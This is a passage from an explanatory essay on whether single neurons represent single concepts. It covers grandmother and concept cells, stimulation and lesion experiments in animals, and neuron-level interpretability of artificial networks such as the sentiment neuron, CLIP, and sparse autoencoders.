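Plaut and McClelland's most basic objection is that it's unclear what counts as "one thing". McClelland had a vase of tulips on his dining table, and it seems absurd to give each tulip its own neuron. But a single neuron for all tulips couldn't distinguish between them, as people can when it matters. Overlapping patterns of activity, like those for chimpanzees and gorillas in the previous section, can represent both what tulips share and how they differ. They add that distributed codes needn't be dense. In their models, tasks in which similar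 inputs need similar outputs produce denser codes, while tasks such as recognizing words and faces produce sparser ones, which reduce interference.

Bowers replied that nobody had ever proposed neurons for unfamiliar things. If McClelland can't identify a particular tulip, he needs no neuron for it, and a combination of neurons at many levels of the visual system can represent its distinctive look. Bowers gave a similar answer in 2017, when Chang and Tsao reported that about 200 neurons in monkeys jointly encode human faces along 50 dimensions. The monkeys didn't know the people, so in Bowers's view no theory predicted a neuron for each face.

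That answers the complaint that the brain would run out of neurons, but it limits the localist part of the theory to the final step of naming a familiar thing. Telling two tulips apart now depends on a distributed code. The theory also allows for weak responses to other things, so such responses can't refute it. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argued that real data don't divide sharply into localist, grandmother-cell and distributed coding, and that it makes more sense to measure how sparse a code is. They also thought that different brain areas probably use different codes.

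### Was the grandmother cell a failed idea?

In *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), the philosopher Ann-Sophie Barwich argues that researchers can learn from treating the grandmother cell as a failed concept, though she grants that the failure isn't clear-cut. She argues that experiments never refuted the concept because nobody had specified it well enough. It was unclear whether the cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether her voice or smell should activate it too. Barwich also argues that concept cells work differently. Grandmother cells were supposed to sit at the top of a hierarchy that combines simple visual features into complex ones, whereas concept cells seem to reflect learned associations. For example, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and when patients saw a blend of Bill Clinton and George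 Bush, the activity of concept cells matched whichever man the patient reported seeing.

Roy (2020), in a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, replies that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing. The original grandmother cell was supposed to respond across several senses, as concept cells do, and a brain must associate sights with sounds and words to learn this. Roy seems right that associative learning doesn't separate the two ideas. His other main argument, that a neuron can't be part of a population code if its activity has a meaning on its own, is weaker. If a neuron fires for both Aniston and Kudrow, its activity means "one of these two", but the activity of other neurons is still needed to identify which one.

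Roy also cites an estimate that 40 percent of neurons in the medial temporal lobe are abstract in this sense. In the 2005 recordings, invariant responses made up 39 percent of the signals that responded to any picture, but only 5 percent of all signals. In an earlier article, *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (2017), he wrote that no one had found a dense code in the brain. But Waydo and colleagues mention an average sparseness of about 33 percent in one part of the monkey's temporal lobe, not far from the 50 percent of a fully dense code.

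The brain may also use both sparse and distributed coding. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, calculated that grandmother cells can store information efficiently, but only alongside other neurons that represent the input in a distributed way.

### Mixed selectivity and populations

Many neuroscientists have stopped asking what each neuron stands for. One reason is *mixed selectivity*, where a neuron responds to a combination of conditions, such as a certain picture during a certain task. Such neurons are hard to interpret, but they make some computations possible.

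Suppose neuron A fires when a monkey sees an apple, neuron B fires when the task is a memory test, and the monkey should press a lever if exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of A and B can determine when to press. The sum would have to be above some threshold for "apple only" and "test only" and below it for "both" and "neither", but the first two sums always add up to the same total as the last two. If a third neuron, C, fires only when both conditions hold, the sum A + B − 2C is 1 when the monkey should press and 0 when it shouldn't. C looks uninformative by itself because it is silent in three of the four situations, but the sum doesn't work without it.

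In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) found many neurons with mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of task features, in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. They altered the data so that no neuron had any average preference for one type of task over another. A decoder (a program that guesses the situation from neural activity) could still identify the task from the whole population by using the responses to combinations. When the monkeys made mistakes, the population's responses to combinations had been less varied. Mixed selectivity was therefore correlated with correct behavior, but this does not show that it caused the behavior.

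Patterns of activity across many neurons also carry information in the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells are found. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 signals from this region in 25 patients as they looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. Decoders trained on some of the pictures could identify the category of pictures left out of training. A strict grandmother-cell code would not allow this, because neurons that respond to one dog would carry no information about another.

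More recent recordings support both descriptions, depending on what the researchers measure. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) covers 721 neurons in 24 people who performed a picture-matching task. According to the preprint, only about 19 to 28 percent of the neurons contributed nothing to decoding a given category, so it describes the code as distributed. This is compatible with a sparseness below 1 percent because the decoder can use any reliable difference in firing, however small, and had only five broad categories to tell apart. Waydo and colleagues counted only very strong responses to individual pictures.

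*Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) instead looks for sparse coding of particular memories. It compares neurons' spike counts for repeated items with their counts for new ones, a method that *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (2022) explains. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few remembered items, the counts for repeated items should include a small number of extreme values. The 2025 study found this pattern only in the hippocampus, and only for items that people later remembered and that had raised the neuron's firing when they first appeared. Sparse coding in these data therefore depends on the pairing of neuron and memory, so averaging a neuron's activity would mostly hide it.

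*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes coding in the visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse, and cites evidence that sparseness doesn't increase between the first visual area, V1, and a later one, V4. In some of the neurons it examines, one feature raises firing and another lowers it, so weak activity is informative as well as strong activity. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) contrasts graded responses in the cortex with selective ones in the medial temporal lobe, and suggests that a full memory combines the two, with the cortex supplying the sensory detail.

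### A neuron can respond without mattering

None of these recordings can establish that a person needs the Aniston neuron to recognize Aniston. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, illustrate this with an imaginary machine that chooses people's meals. A small light on the machine turns red before it serves pie and green before it serves salad. Someone who recorded only the light would find it perfectly selective, but the machine would serve the same meals if the light were unplugged.

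They support this with an experiment on monkeys that had learned to distinguish pictures of trees from other pictures. A decoder using recordings of 219 neurons correctly identified the category of picture 83 percent of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference. Leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both, but more strongly to one, made the decoder much worse. The decoder could do without the most selective neurons probably because each of them responded to only some of the trees. However, the researchers removed the neurons from the data and not from a brain, so the result applies only to their decoder. The monkeys' brains may have used the same neurons differently.

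Thomas and French also point out that brain damage doesn't seem to erase knowledge of a single person. A review of 79 patients who had lost knowledge of some category, such as animals or fruit, included nobody who had lost knowledge of just one familiar thing. This is evidence against the idea that neurons stand for one thing each and sit close together. It has little bearing on the sparse code that Waydo and colleagues describe, in which each neuron responds to dozens of things, so no injury could remove everything about one person while sparing everyone else.

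Concept cells may not serve recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. Since the region is important for forming long-term memories, a person without the Aniston neuron might still recognize Jennifer Aniston and only have trouble remembering later that they had seen her.

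An experiment in which a neuron controls something can still leave open how much behavior depends on individual neurons. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) describes a study by Cerf and colleagues in which patients saw two overlapping pictures, and a computer brightened whichever picture's neuron was firing more. By thinking about the target picture, patients made it fully visible in 596 of 864 trials. They could evidently control these neurons, but the neurons affected the screen only because the experimenters had connected them to it.

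Thomas and French describe three ways the brain might be wired. The selective neurons might have no connection to the neurons that produce speech and movement. They might be a bottleneck through which nearly all the information must pass. Or they might feed into behavior alongside a much larger distributed population, which Thomas and French think is most likely. An electrode in one of the selective neurons would record the same burst of firing in all three cases, but destroying these neurons would abolish recognition only if they were a bottleneck.

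## Stimulating and destroying neurons in animals

An experimenter can tell these three kinds of wiring apart only by changing a neuron's activity and watching what the animal does. The effects are clearest in escape reflexes, where a single neuron can start a whole movement.

### Command neurons

A startled fish bends into the shape of a C and darts away. *The archerfish predictive C-start* explains how one cell can produce the bend. A fish has two Mauthner neurons, one on each side of the brain, and each sends a thick, fast fiber across the midline and down the spinal cord. If the left neuron fires, a single *spike* (the brief electrical pulse neurons use to signal) travels down the right side of the body, where the muscles contract almost simultaneously and bend the fish to the right. The wiring lets only one of the two neurons fire.

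In 1978 Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a *command neuron* must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behavior. *Reticulospinal Systems for Tuning Motor Commands* calls the Mauthner neuron perhaps the prototype, but it may not be necessary, because researchers who destroyed it have repeatedly seen at least some C-starts that were just as fast and powerful as before. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, can escape through one pathway that requires its command neurons and another that doesn't, according to *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales*.

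*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* describes a similar case in zebrafish larvae. Activating one neuron of a certain type with light could make a larva start hunting with no prey present, and destroying neurons of this type impaired hunting. A single neuron can therefore be enough to start a hunt, but only the group comes close to being necessary, and the paper proposes calling the group a "command system". It notes that biologists have found a few true command neurons in invertebrates, but that individual neurons in larger nervous systems are unlikely to be necessary because other neurons can compensate for their loss.

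A neuron can also affect a behavior by suppressing it. Inhibitory neurons make the Mauthner neurons less likely to fire. *A choice motif* describes an experiment in which Koyama and colleagues used a laser to destroy the inhibitory neurons on one side of a zebrafish larva's brain. The larvae then escaped faster and turned toward the damaged side more often, effects that an experimenter looking only for lost behavior would have missed.

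Escapes may be unusually easy to trigger by stimulating a single neuron. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* contrasts fast, stereotyped escapes that run through command neurons with slower, more flexible ones that seem to lack them. It also mentions leech neurons that are active during competing behaviors, such as swimming and shortening the body. Stimulating one of these neurons can produce two different behaviors, so a neuron that can trigger a behavior may not be specific to it.

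### Single cells in the mammalian cortex

Early experiments on mammals used electrodes, which activate an unknown number of cells at once. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Salzman, Britten and Newsome had monkeys report which way a cloud of dots was moving when only some dots moved together. The researchers passed a weak current through a visual area called MT, where neurons that prefer the same direction of motion lie close together. At roughly half the sites they stimulated, the current significantly biased the monkeys' reports, nearly always toward the direction the nearby neurons preferred. This was strong evidence that these neurons contribute to perception, but it couldn't show how few of them would be enough to bias a report.

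*What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes a 2008 experiment in which researchers stimulated single neurons in the barrel cortex of rats, the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. The rats first learned to lick when they noticed a current in this area. Once the rats could report small currents, the researchers mixed in trials where they made just one neuron fire. On average, this induced a lick on 5 percent of trials. The effect varied a lot between cells. It was weak for neurons that seemed to be excitatory, and stronger but more variable for those that seemed to be inhibitory.

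An effect of this size is hard to see in any one cell. If a rat licks on 10 percent of trials without stimulation and 15 percent with it, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 350 trials of each kind. The result therefore depends on averaging over many cells, and a short experiment can miss a real effect of a single neuron.

Single cells closer to the muscles have more obvious effects. In the facial nucleus, which controls the rat's whiskers directly, each spike in one cell causes a brief twitch, usually of a single whisker, after a fixed delay. Single cells in motor cortex can also move whiskers, but the movement unfolds more slowly and depends on the pattern of spikes.

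The pattern of spikes also matters in barrel cortex. Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, found that rats detected stimulation of an excitatory neuron more easily when its spikes came at irregular intervals. The number of spikes made no difference. If the rest of the brain simply added up activity, more spikes should have been easier to notice.

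In *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021) looked for an explanation by simulating 2,600 neurons, about as many as lie within 0.2 millimeters of the stimulated cell. They compared a readout that sums the network's recent activity with one that subtracts the activity of a moment earlier. If stimulation raises activity by 5 units and holds it there, the second readout registers a change of 5 and then nothing, however long the stimulation lasts. An irregular current keeps producing new changes, which give this readout more chances to respond. A simple circuit that performs this subtraction reproduced the main features of the rats' behavior, while the summing readout did not. The model shows that one cell's influence depends heavily on how other cells read its activity, though it doesn't prove that rats have such a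 circuit.

The effect of stimulating a single neuron depends on which neuron it is. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018), rats had to detect a real but very faint touch on a whisker while one neuron was made to fire extra spikes. Most excitatory neurons made no difference, but a few in the deep layers that were already very sensitive to whisker touch improved detection surprisingly strongly. Single inhibitory neurons also improved it. At least among excitatory neurons, a strong response to the touch went together with influence over the rat's report, a link that the recordings of concept cells could not establish.

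### Choosing neurons with light

*Optogenetics* gives experimenters more control. They add a gene for a light-sensitive channel to some neurons, so that light makes those neurons fire. In a 2008 experiment, researchers lit a whole patch of mouse barrel cortex. Trained mice could detect one spike in each of about 300 neurons or five spikes in each of about 60, which is about 300 spikes in total in both cases.

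Newer microscopes split a laser into many beams and aim each at a chosen cell. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) used this method in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* and trained mice to lick whenever they noticed stimulation. They started with light over the whole area, gradually dimmed it, then targeted 200 chosen neurons, and finally tested groups as small as five. Typically, fewer than half of the targeted neurons responded, so the researchers counted only those.

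Detection followed a steep S-shaped curve. It rose 10 percent of the way from its floor to its ceiling with 14 active neurons, halfway with 22, and 90 percent of the way with 37. Near the middle, each extra neuron raised the chance of a lick by about 5 percentage points. With only a handful of neurons active, another one added much less, and above 40 or so it added almost nothing. The effect of one neuron in this task therefore depends on how many others are firing. (These are averages over 11 sessions with six mice, and the 10 percent point varied widely between sessions.)

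At about ten spikes per neuron, 14 neurons fire about 140 spikes, roughly half the 2008 figure. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including that the neurons they stimulated were closer together and that the earlier count relied on estimates from brain tissue examined afterwards. As a possible reason their threshold is so much higher than one neuron, they point out that most of the single-cell experiments stimulated layer 5, which sends the cortex's output to other areas, while they stimulated the shallower layer 2/3.

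The animals in these experiments only had to notice that something had happened. Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) set a harder task in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*. Seven mice learned to lick when they saw stripes of one orientation and to hold back when they saw stripes at right angles to those. For each orientation, the researchers picked about 40 neurons in visual cortex that naturally responded to it. They then stimulated one group or the other with no stripes on the screen.

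One mouse responded correctly in its first session. The other six could tell the two groups apart after several sessions in which the stimulation accompanied faint stripes. Over the following weeks, mice were right 89 percent of the time with stimulation alone and 91 percent with real stripes. Performance leveled off at about 20 neurons, and neurons in layer 5 were more effective than the same number in layer 2/3.

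The smallest groups that worked had two neurons, both in layer 5. This evidence is weak because it comes from the two most sensitive mice, with 24 and 23 trials and results just under the usual threshold for significance. No mouse responded reliably to single neurons. But if those tests had as few trials, they could not have detected an effect as small as the one in rats.

Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, also changed behavior by stimulating two neurons. Their mice had learned to lick when they saw one pattern of stripes, which activated a recognizable group of about 14 of the recorded neurons, the *Go ensemble*. The researchers used a statistical model to find the members whose activity best predicted the rest of the group's. Stimulating two of these improved the mice's performance when the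 stripes were faint. It could also trigger licking without any stripes, but only if the rest of the ensemble became active, so more than two neurons were active when the mouse licked.

### How a small group recruits a larger one

Marshel and colleagues saw the same kind of spread. Stimulating neurons that prefer one orientation activated others with that preference, even in mice that had never learned the task. They offer a model in which the number of neurons needed to set off a group of $N$ grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so a group four times as large would need only twice as many. The connections have to be strong enough to amplify a small input but weak enough that random firing doesn't set off the whole group and make the animal see stripes that aren't there.

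Dalgleish and colleagues instead found that nearby neurons mostly became less active, and that this suppression grew stronger as they stimulated more neurons. Only the activity of the stimulated neurons predicted whether a mouse would lick. The results may differ because Dalgleish and colleagues selected neurons that had the light-sensitive channel, regardless of what those neurons normally responded to.

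Later work suggests that both effects can occur together. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025), researchers stimulated neurons that respond to illusory contours, edges that people see where nothing is drawn. Related neurons briefly became active, and then activity in the surrounding population fell. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) tracks the effects of stimulation in other brain areas. A decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could classify the activity evoked by stimulating neurons that prefer the same orientation. Both results concern neural activity, so they don't show that the animal would act on it.

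### What the animals had been taught

Most of these animals received rewards for reporting the stimulation, which gave them a reason to learn to detect it. The number of neurons that had to be stimulated for them to notice therefore depends partly on training, and is hard to apply to ordinary perception. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites an experiment by Ni and Maunsell in which monkeys practiced detecting a current in visual cortex. Over a few thousand trials, the weakest current they could detect fell from about 50 microamperes to 5.

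The mice in Dalgleish's experiment improved too. In the groups that the researchers followed over two sessions, the lick rate rose from 17 to 28 percent. The rise was about the same whether the researchers stimulated the same neurons again or different ones, so the mice had apparently learned something about stimulation in general. *Learning in a sensory cortical microstimulation task is associated with elevated representational stability* (2023) reports that the activity evoked by stimulation is more stable in mice that learn such a task than in mice that don't, though this doesn't establish whether learning causes the stability or the reverse.

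A trained lick also doesn't show what the animal experienced. The mouse may have felt a touch on its whiskers, or it may have felt something unlike any normal sensation and learned to treat it as a signal for sugar water.

Marshel and colleagues partly answer this. When they switched to stimulating new neurons with the same orientation preferences, the mice responded correctly at once. Three of the seven mice eventually learned to distinguish groups of randomly chosen neurons, but that skill did not carry over to new random groups. Stimulating the tuned neurons seems to have resembled seeing the stripes in some way that mattered to the mice. Carrillo-Reid's mice had trained on real stripes and Salzman's monkeys on real dots, so they are less likely to have learned their responses from the stimulation itself, and the zebrafish larvae needed no training to hunt.

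### Removing brain tissue

Destroying one chosen neuron in a brain is technically difficult, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. Most evidence about which neurons a mammal needs for a behavior therefore comes from removing or silencing many cells at once.

In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Karl Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. The more he removed, the more errors they made, and which part he removed mattered much less. Lashley concluded that maze learning depends on the cortex as a whole. But a rat can find its way by sight, touch and smell, and removing more cortex is likely to destroy more of these abilities. Damage to several specialized areas could therefore produce the same gradual decline, so his results don't show that function was distributed within each area.

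How suddenly the tissue stops working also matters. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, temporarily silenced motor cortex in rats that had learned a precise sequence of movements, and a region called Nif in songbirds. The rats' movements and the birds' songs deteriorated severely. Yet both skills recovered on their own after the researchers permanently destroyed the same areas. Recordings in the birds showed that silencing Nif disturbed a second region, HVC, which helps produce the song. HVC's activity returned to normal within days of the permanent damage, which suggests why the song recovered.

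A made-up example shows how this can happen. A downstream neuron should fire at the right moment in a song and stay silent otherwise. Region A sends it a constant input of 4, which contains no information about the song. Region B sends 8 at the right moment and 4 at other times.

| Situation | Input at the right moment | Input at other times | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 12 | 8 | 10 | fires correctly |
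| A suddenly silenced | 8 | 4 | 10 | never fires |
| A destroyed, some days later | 8 | 4 | 6 | fires correctly |

Silencing A stops the song even though A contributes nothing to its timing. After a few days, the downstream neuron has lowered its threshold and the song returns. Replacing A's input with its average, as mean ablation does in an artificial network, would have caused no failure at all. Recovery can mislead in the opposite direction, however, since a brain may find a new way to do what the lost tissue used to do. (Self-repair in language models is different, because it happens within a single forward pass and involves no change to the weights.)

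### Removing transistors from a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the removal method on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviors. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked which games still started.

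Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. The chip has no circuitry for any particular game. Its transistors carry out basic operations, such as adding two digits, that every program can use. A researcher who didn't know this might see that removing certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong* and call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

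This can happen when a damaged adder gives wrong answers only for certain pairs of numbers. If *Donkey Kong* adds such a pair while starting up and the other games don't, only *Donkey Kong* fails. Removing the transistor correctly shows that the game needs it under these conditions, but not that running the game is the transistor's purpose. A test with hundreds of programs would probably have found others that fail too, so claiming that a part is specific to one behavior requires testing a wide range of behaviors.

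Dedicated roles may be more common among brain cells than among the chip's parts, and brains, unlike the chip, adapt to damage. The experiment is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from removing parts, but it isn't evidence of how specialized neurons are.

### Activating and disrupting the same group

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues activated the Go ensemble in mice. They also disrupted it by stimulating 6 to 13 neurons outside it while the mouse looked at the Go stripes. They suggest that such ensembles appear to be both necessary and sufficient for the behavior, but their numbers make necessity doubtful.

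The Go ensemble normally appeared on 88 percent of Go trials, but during the disruption it appeared on only about 4 percent. The mice's performance score fell much less, from 81.5 to 66.8 percent. This score is the share of Go trials on which the mouse licked minus the share of other trials on which it wrongly licked, so random licking would give about zero. Since the mice kept about four-fifths of their score, they must have relied largely on other neurons, perhaps outside the small patch that the microscope recorded, or on the weakened activity that remained.

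The curve from Dalgleish's experiment suggests how a few neurons can be enough to start a behavior that doesn't depend on any of them. Detection was close to its ceiling when 37 neurons were stimulated. If a touch activated 60 equally effective neurons, the animal could lose 20 of them and still detect the touch almost every time. Yet stimulating 37 of those neurons without a touch would usually make the animal lick.

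## What single neurons in artificial networks respond to

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on any amount of text or any number of images, which they can't do in a brain with electrodes or microscopes. They can also hold a neuron at a chosen value while the network runs. In 2017 a group at OpenAI did both with a neuron that looked about as specialized as the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

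### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, a design common before transformers. It read one byte at a time and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 memory cells (its neurons), each holding one number. The researchers gave it no labels for favorable and unfavorable reviews.

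Radford and colleagues then ran film reviews from the website IMDB through the network and trained a simple classifier to sort them into favorable and unfavorable, using the values of the cells at the end of each review. One cell tracked sentiment closely. A threshold on that cell alone classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 cells. They took this to mean that the one cell held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

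They also fixed the cell at +1 or −1 and let the network write new reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. The printed samples suggest that the cell is nearly enough to set the tone of a review, but the paper gives no success rate.

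It is unclear why sentiment ended up in one cell. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment is a good predictor of what a reviewer will write next. They also point out that an LSTM updates its memory cell by cell, which may encourage features to line up with single cells, as the nonlinear function may do in an MLP block.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment cell from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier for each of four sets of reviews. SST and MR contain short film reviews, CR contains customer reviews of products, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews.

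| Cells the classifier used | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| all except the sentiment cell | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| only the sentiment cell | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment cell, accuracy did not fall by as much as 0.7 percentage points on any of the datasets. It rose slightly on SST, where two more sentences were classified correctly out of about 1,800 in the test set. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 cells and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers were more accurate on SST than the sentiment cell alone.

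The sentiment cell contains nearly as much usable information about sentiment as 100 ordinary cells, so it is unusual. But the 4,096 cells make up about 40 groups of 100, and most groups of that size contain more of this information than the sentiment cell does.

The removal was also limited, because Donnelly and Roegiest dropped the cell's value only after the network had finished reading. An LSTM computes each cell's next value partly from the current values of the others, so the sentiment cell may have already passed information to them during reading. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier doesn't need this cell, much as Thomas and French's decoder didn't need the monkeys' most selective neurons. It doesn't test whether the network could write a consistently angry review without the cell.

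The sentiment cell has appeared in more than one training run. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version of the network and found a sentiment cell with the opposite sign to the original. Engineers at Nvidia had found the same thing.

However, what the network stores at the end of a review may be narrower than the review's overall sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review, accuracy with all 4,096 cells fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, which is close to chance. On full-length IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one added word but not with ten. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment cell as a running estimate of local mood. A classifier that uses only the cells' final values picks up the mood of the last few words, which usually matches the verdict of the whole review.

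### Multimodal neurons

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, matches pictures with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some of its neurons resemble the concept cells of the medial temporal lobe. One, much like the Halle Berry neuron, responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn.

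OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, reports that most neurons in one version of CLIP were readily interpretable, including some for emotions, regions of the world and styles of art. The researchers identified what each neuron responds to by collecting the pictures in a dataset that activated it most strongly and by generating artificial pictures optimized to activate it as much as possible. Both methods capture only a neuron's strongest responses, so they can miss what activates it more weakly.

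Some concepts seemed to have no neuron. CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighborhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron and couldn't break the recognition down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They thought the information was probably stored along a direction or in some more complicated form.

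One neuron in CLIP responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by adding those characters to it. They describe this as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but writing on a picture changes the activity of many neurons at once, so the result doesn't isolate this neuron's effect. It does show how a neuron with a sensible theme can still cause errors. Another neuron fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, a grouping that can do harm even if it is easy to describe.

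### Polysemantic neurons and the turn to sparse autoencoders

Other neurons seemed to have no theme. In one image model, for example, a now well-known neuron fired for cats' faces as well as for car fronts. Many researchers attributed such polysemantic neurons to superposition, though it is only one possible cause, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses.

Language models looked even less promising. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of sample passages. Each description was scored by the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations. The vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored 0.8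 or higher, but most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

Even descriptions with high scores often failed to match what the neurons responded to. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Only 64 percent of the words and phrases that fit a description activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of those that activated it fit the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not for "Thursday".

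The scoring method explains how such errors went unnoticed. Each score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as firing for "2000" and "2001". To expose the mistake, one of the five random passages would have to contain "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is

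$$1-(1-0.0001)^5 \approx 0.0005,$$

so the wrong description gets a perfect score 99.95 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predicted how neurons affect the model's answers. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of neurons described as responding to years with those from a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the concept worked much better, but still required replacing the activations of hundreds of neurons. They found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as predicted.

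Results like these encouraged researchers to look for directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form, an SAE turns a vector of activations $x$ into feature values $f$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

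$$f = \text{ReLU}(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c.$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activating many features or activating them strongly.

For example, suppose two neurons each respond to a mixture of things, one to cats and cars and the other to boats and cars. A cat gives the activations (1, 0), a boat (0, 1) and a car (0.71, 0.71). The SAE could rebuild the car's activations from 0.71 of "cat" and 0.71 of "boat", which add up to 1.42 in the second term. A separate "car" feature adds only 1, so training favors having one. But a picture of a faint cat and a faint boat gives the same activations as a car, so the SAE will wrongly represent it as a car.

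An SAE is therefore a model of the network, with its own assumptions. Researchers accepted this because they thought the neurons themselves responded to too many unrelated things to be interpreted.

### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started the automated-description project at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. For comparison, when Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

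A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and what triggers one may be unrelated to what triggers the other. Counting poles instead of whole neurons therefore makes neurons look simpler. If 90 percent of poles have a single role, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81 percent of neurons have a single role at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two roles can be unrelated, so raising and lowering the activation can have unrelated effects.

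Cammarata also offers an alternative to superposition as an explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons represents several unrelated features with the same neuron, and which features share a neuron depends mainly on whether they interfere with each other. Under *recursive generalization*, Cammarata's alternative, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw this neuron only after training might think its triggers had nothing in common.

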